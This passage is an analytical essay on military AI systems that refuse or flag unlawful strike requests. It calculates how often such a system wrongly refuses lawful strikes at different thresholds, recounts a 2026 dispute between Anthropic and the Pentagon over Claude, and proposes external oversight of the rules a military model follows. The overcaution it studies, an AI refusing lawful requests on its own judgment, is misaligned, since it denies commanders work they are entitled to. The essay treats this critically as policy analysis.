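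An advisory system could have more influence if someone besides the commander learned of its warnings. Probasco and Jang consider a drone that reports to a higher headquarters when a local commander disregards it. The commander can still go ahead, but has to expect questions. This would create some of the same pressure as a lawyer's written objection, such as Mora's unsigned memo in 2003. Reporting would do little good if the higher headquarters had ordered the strike.

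### Mistaken refusals

When unlawful requests are rare, even an accurate AI can refuse more lawful requests than unlawful ones. Suppose a staff submits 1,000 strike requests, of which 20 are unlawful. The AI refuses 90 per cent of the unlawful requests and 5 per cent of the 980 lawful ones. It refuses 18 unlawful strikes and 49 lawful ones, and prepares the other two unlawful strikes. Nearly three out of four refusals are mistakes, although the AI judges about 95 per cent of all requests correctly.

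The designers can shift this balance by changing how certain the AI must be before it refuses. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two show invented results for a higher and a lower threshold.

| When the AI refuses | Unlawful strikes refused | Unlawful strikes prepared | Lawful strikes refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when illegality is plain (50% of unlawful, 0.5% of lawful) | 10 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
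| In doubtful cases too (90% and 5%) | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| On slight suspicion (95% and 20%) | 19 | 1 | 196 | 9% |

Blocking doubtful strikes as well as plainly illegal ones stops eight more unlawful strikes but also blocks 44 more lawful ones, or between five and six for each unlawful strike. That may be worthwhile, depending on what happens to the lawful strikes it blocks. Extending the block to strikes under only slight suspicion is hard to defend, because it stops one more unlawful strike and blocks 147 more lawful ones.

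If a refusal only delays a planned strike for an hour while a lawyer reviews it, 49 mistaken refusals do little harm. The ten lawyers in the earlier example, who had about five minutes for each of 1,000 targets, would have 72 minutes for each of the 67 requests that the AI refused. If troops are under fire, they can die during an hour's delay. A command could therefore let the AI hold doubtful requests for review in deliberate targeting, but have it refuse only plainly illegal requests in self-defence. The command would have to stop units from claiming self-defence just to get the easier rule.

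The lawyers would also need to review some of the requests the AI accepted. Two of those 933 are unlawful, and a random sample of 50 would have only about a one in ten chance of including either. A few weeks of sampling would reveal a common error, but a rare one could go undetected for months.

An AI that only advises passes the same problem to the commander. If the commander follows two-thirds of its 67 warnings but can't tell correct warnings from mistaken ones, this stops 12 unlawful strikes and about 33 lawful ones. Automatic refusal would stop six more unlawful strikes and about 16 more lawful ones. A commander with good judgement would do better, and one who wants the strikes anyway would do worse.

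The results also depend on how common unlawful requests are. With 200 unlawful requests in 1,000, the same AI would make 180 correct refusals and 40 mistaken ones. During an attempted coup, a large share of the important orders might be unlawful, so most refusals would be right. But by then the staff would have spent years with a system whose refusals were usually wrong, and a leader planning a coup could point to that record to justify turning it off. This favours reserving automatic refusal for plainly illegal orders, where mistakes are rare enough for officers to take each refusal seriously.

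### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed about who should choose among these settings. In February the department demanded access to Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri 2026) describes the dispute up to March.

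President Trump banned the government from using Anthropic's products. Hours later, on 28 February, American forces began bombing Iran while still using Claude in the Maven targeting system. By 5 March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never publicly applied to an American company. Anthropic sued within days, calling the decision unlawful. Palantir, which makes Maven, said on 12 March that it was still using Claude, which the Pentagon planned to phase out.

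"Any lawful purpose" does not settle who decides what is lawful, though it sounds like a legal side-constraint. If the Pentagon's lawyers and the OLC decide, the AI has to accept its superior's reading of the law. Anthropic's two exceptions were more like rules of engagement than legal rules, in that they were stricter than the law, but a supplier had written them.

The department had a reasonable case that an elected government, not a company, should choose among lawful methods of war. Anthropic's case was better on autonomous weapons than on surveillance. It said its technology was not ready to fire weapons without a human decision, and a manufacturer is well placed to judge that. How far a government may watch its citizens is a political question on which Anthropic has no special authority, though a company may still decline to sell its product for a purpose it objects to.

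The dispute concerned a contract, and apparently did not involve the constitution, the document Anthropic published in January 2026 to set out Claude's values. In it, Anthropic says it wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This is close to what Forethought recommends for military AI. But the constitution covers only "our mainline, general-access Claude models", and Anthropic says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

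Anthropic told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri concludes that the right to refuse does not extend to the military's version of Claude. Anthropic's statement is less definite, because a military model could still have had some or all of the same training. The practical result is similar for anyone outside the company and the Pentagon, since they can't rely on the published constitution to know what a military model will refuse.

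### Who sets the legal constraint

Abiri says Anthropic has resisted a government harder than any other major AI company has. But he argues that decisions about using AI to choose bombing targets should rest with legislatures, treaties and the public, rather than depend on one chief executive's courage. Forethought's policy paper adds the practical problem that a company may have no way to find out whether its customer is respecting the limits, because government contracts often forbid the supplier to keep any data. The first days of the Iran war also showed that neither side could end the relationship quickly once staff depended on the model.

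The Defense Department should not write the constraint alone either. It can rescind the directive that contains its rules on autonomous weapons, and Forethought reports that no specific rules cover its general-purpose AI systems. A department that wrote the limits, interpreted them and retrained the model could remove any limit that became inconvenient.

Dividing these tasks would make that harder. Congress could list the acts that no government AI may assist, such as attacks on people who have surrendered or the use of force to keep a defeated president in office. It could do this in the defence bill it passes every year. The department would add its own rules of engagement, which could make the AI more cautious than the statute requires, but not less. The developer would train the model to follow both sets of rules. A body outside the chain of command, with security clearances and military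 lawyers on its staff, would test the model before use and after each retraining.

O'Keefe and colleagues think perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal is that such requirements could slow the government's adoption of AI. In a war, this would be a serious disadvantage, since an enemy may not accept a similar delay. The outside body could reduce the delay by approving minor updates quickly and keeping full reviews for changes that affect how the model treats the law.

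Someone would still have to settle disputed readings of the law under this arrangement. The AI could follow the department's lawyers on most of them, record its disagreement and send the record to the outside body. It would refuse to carry out the acts on Congress's list, no matter what the department's lawyers said. A president could change the list only by persuading Congress to amend it, but could still try to have the model retrained in secret. The outside body would therefore need access to the version the armed forces use, including on classified networks.
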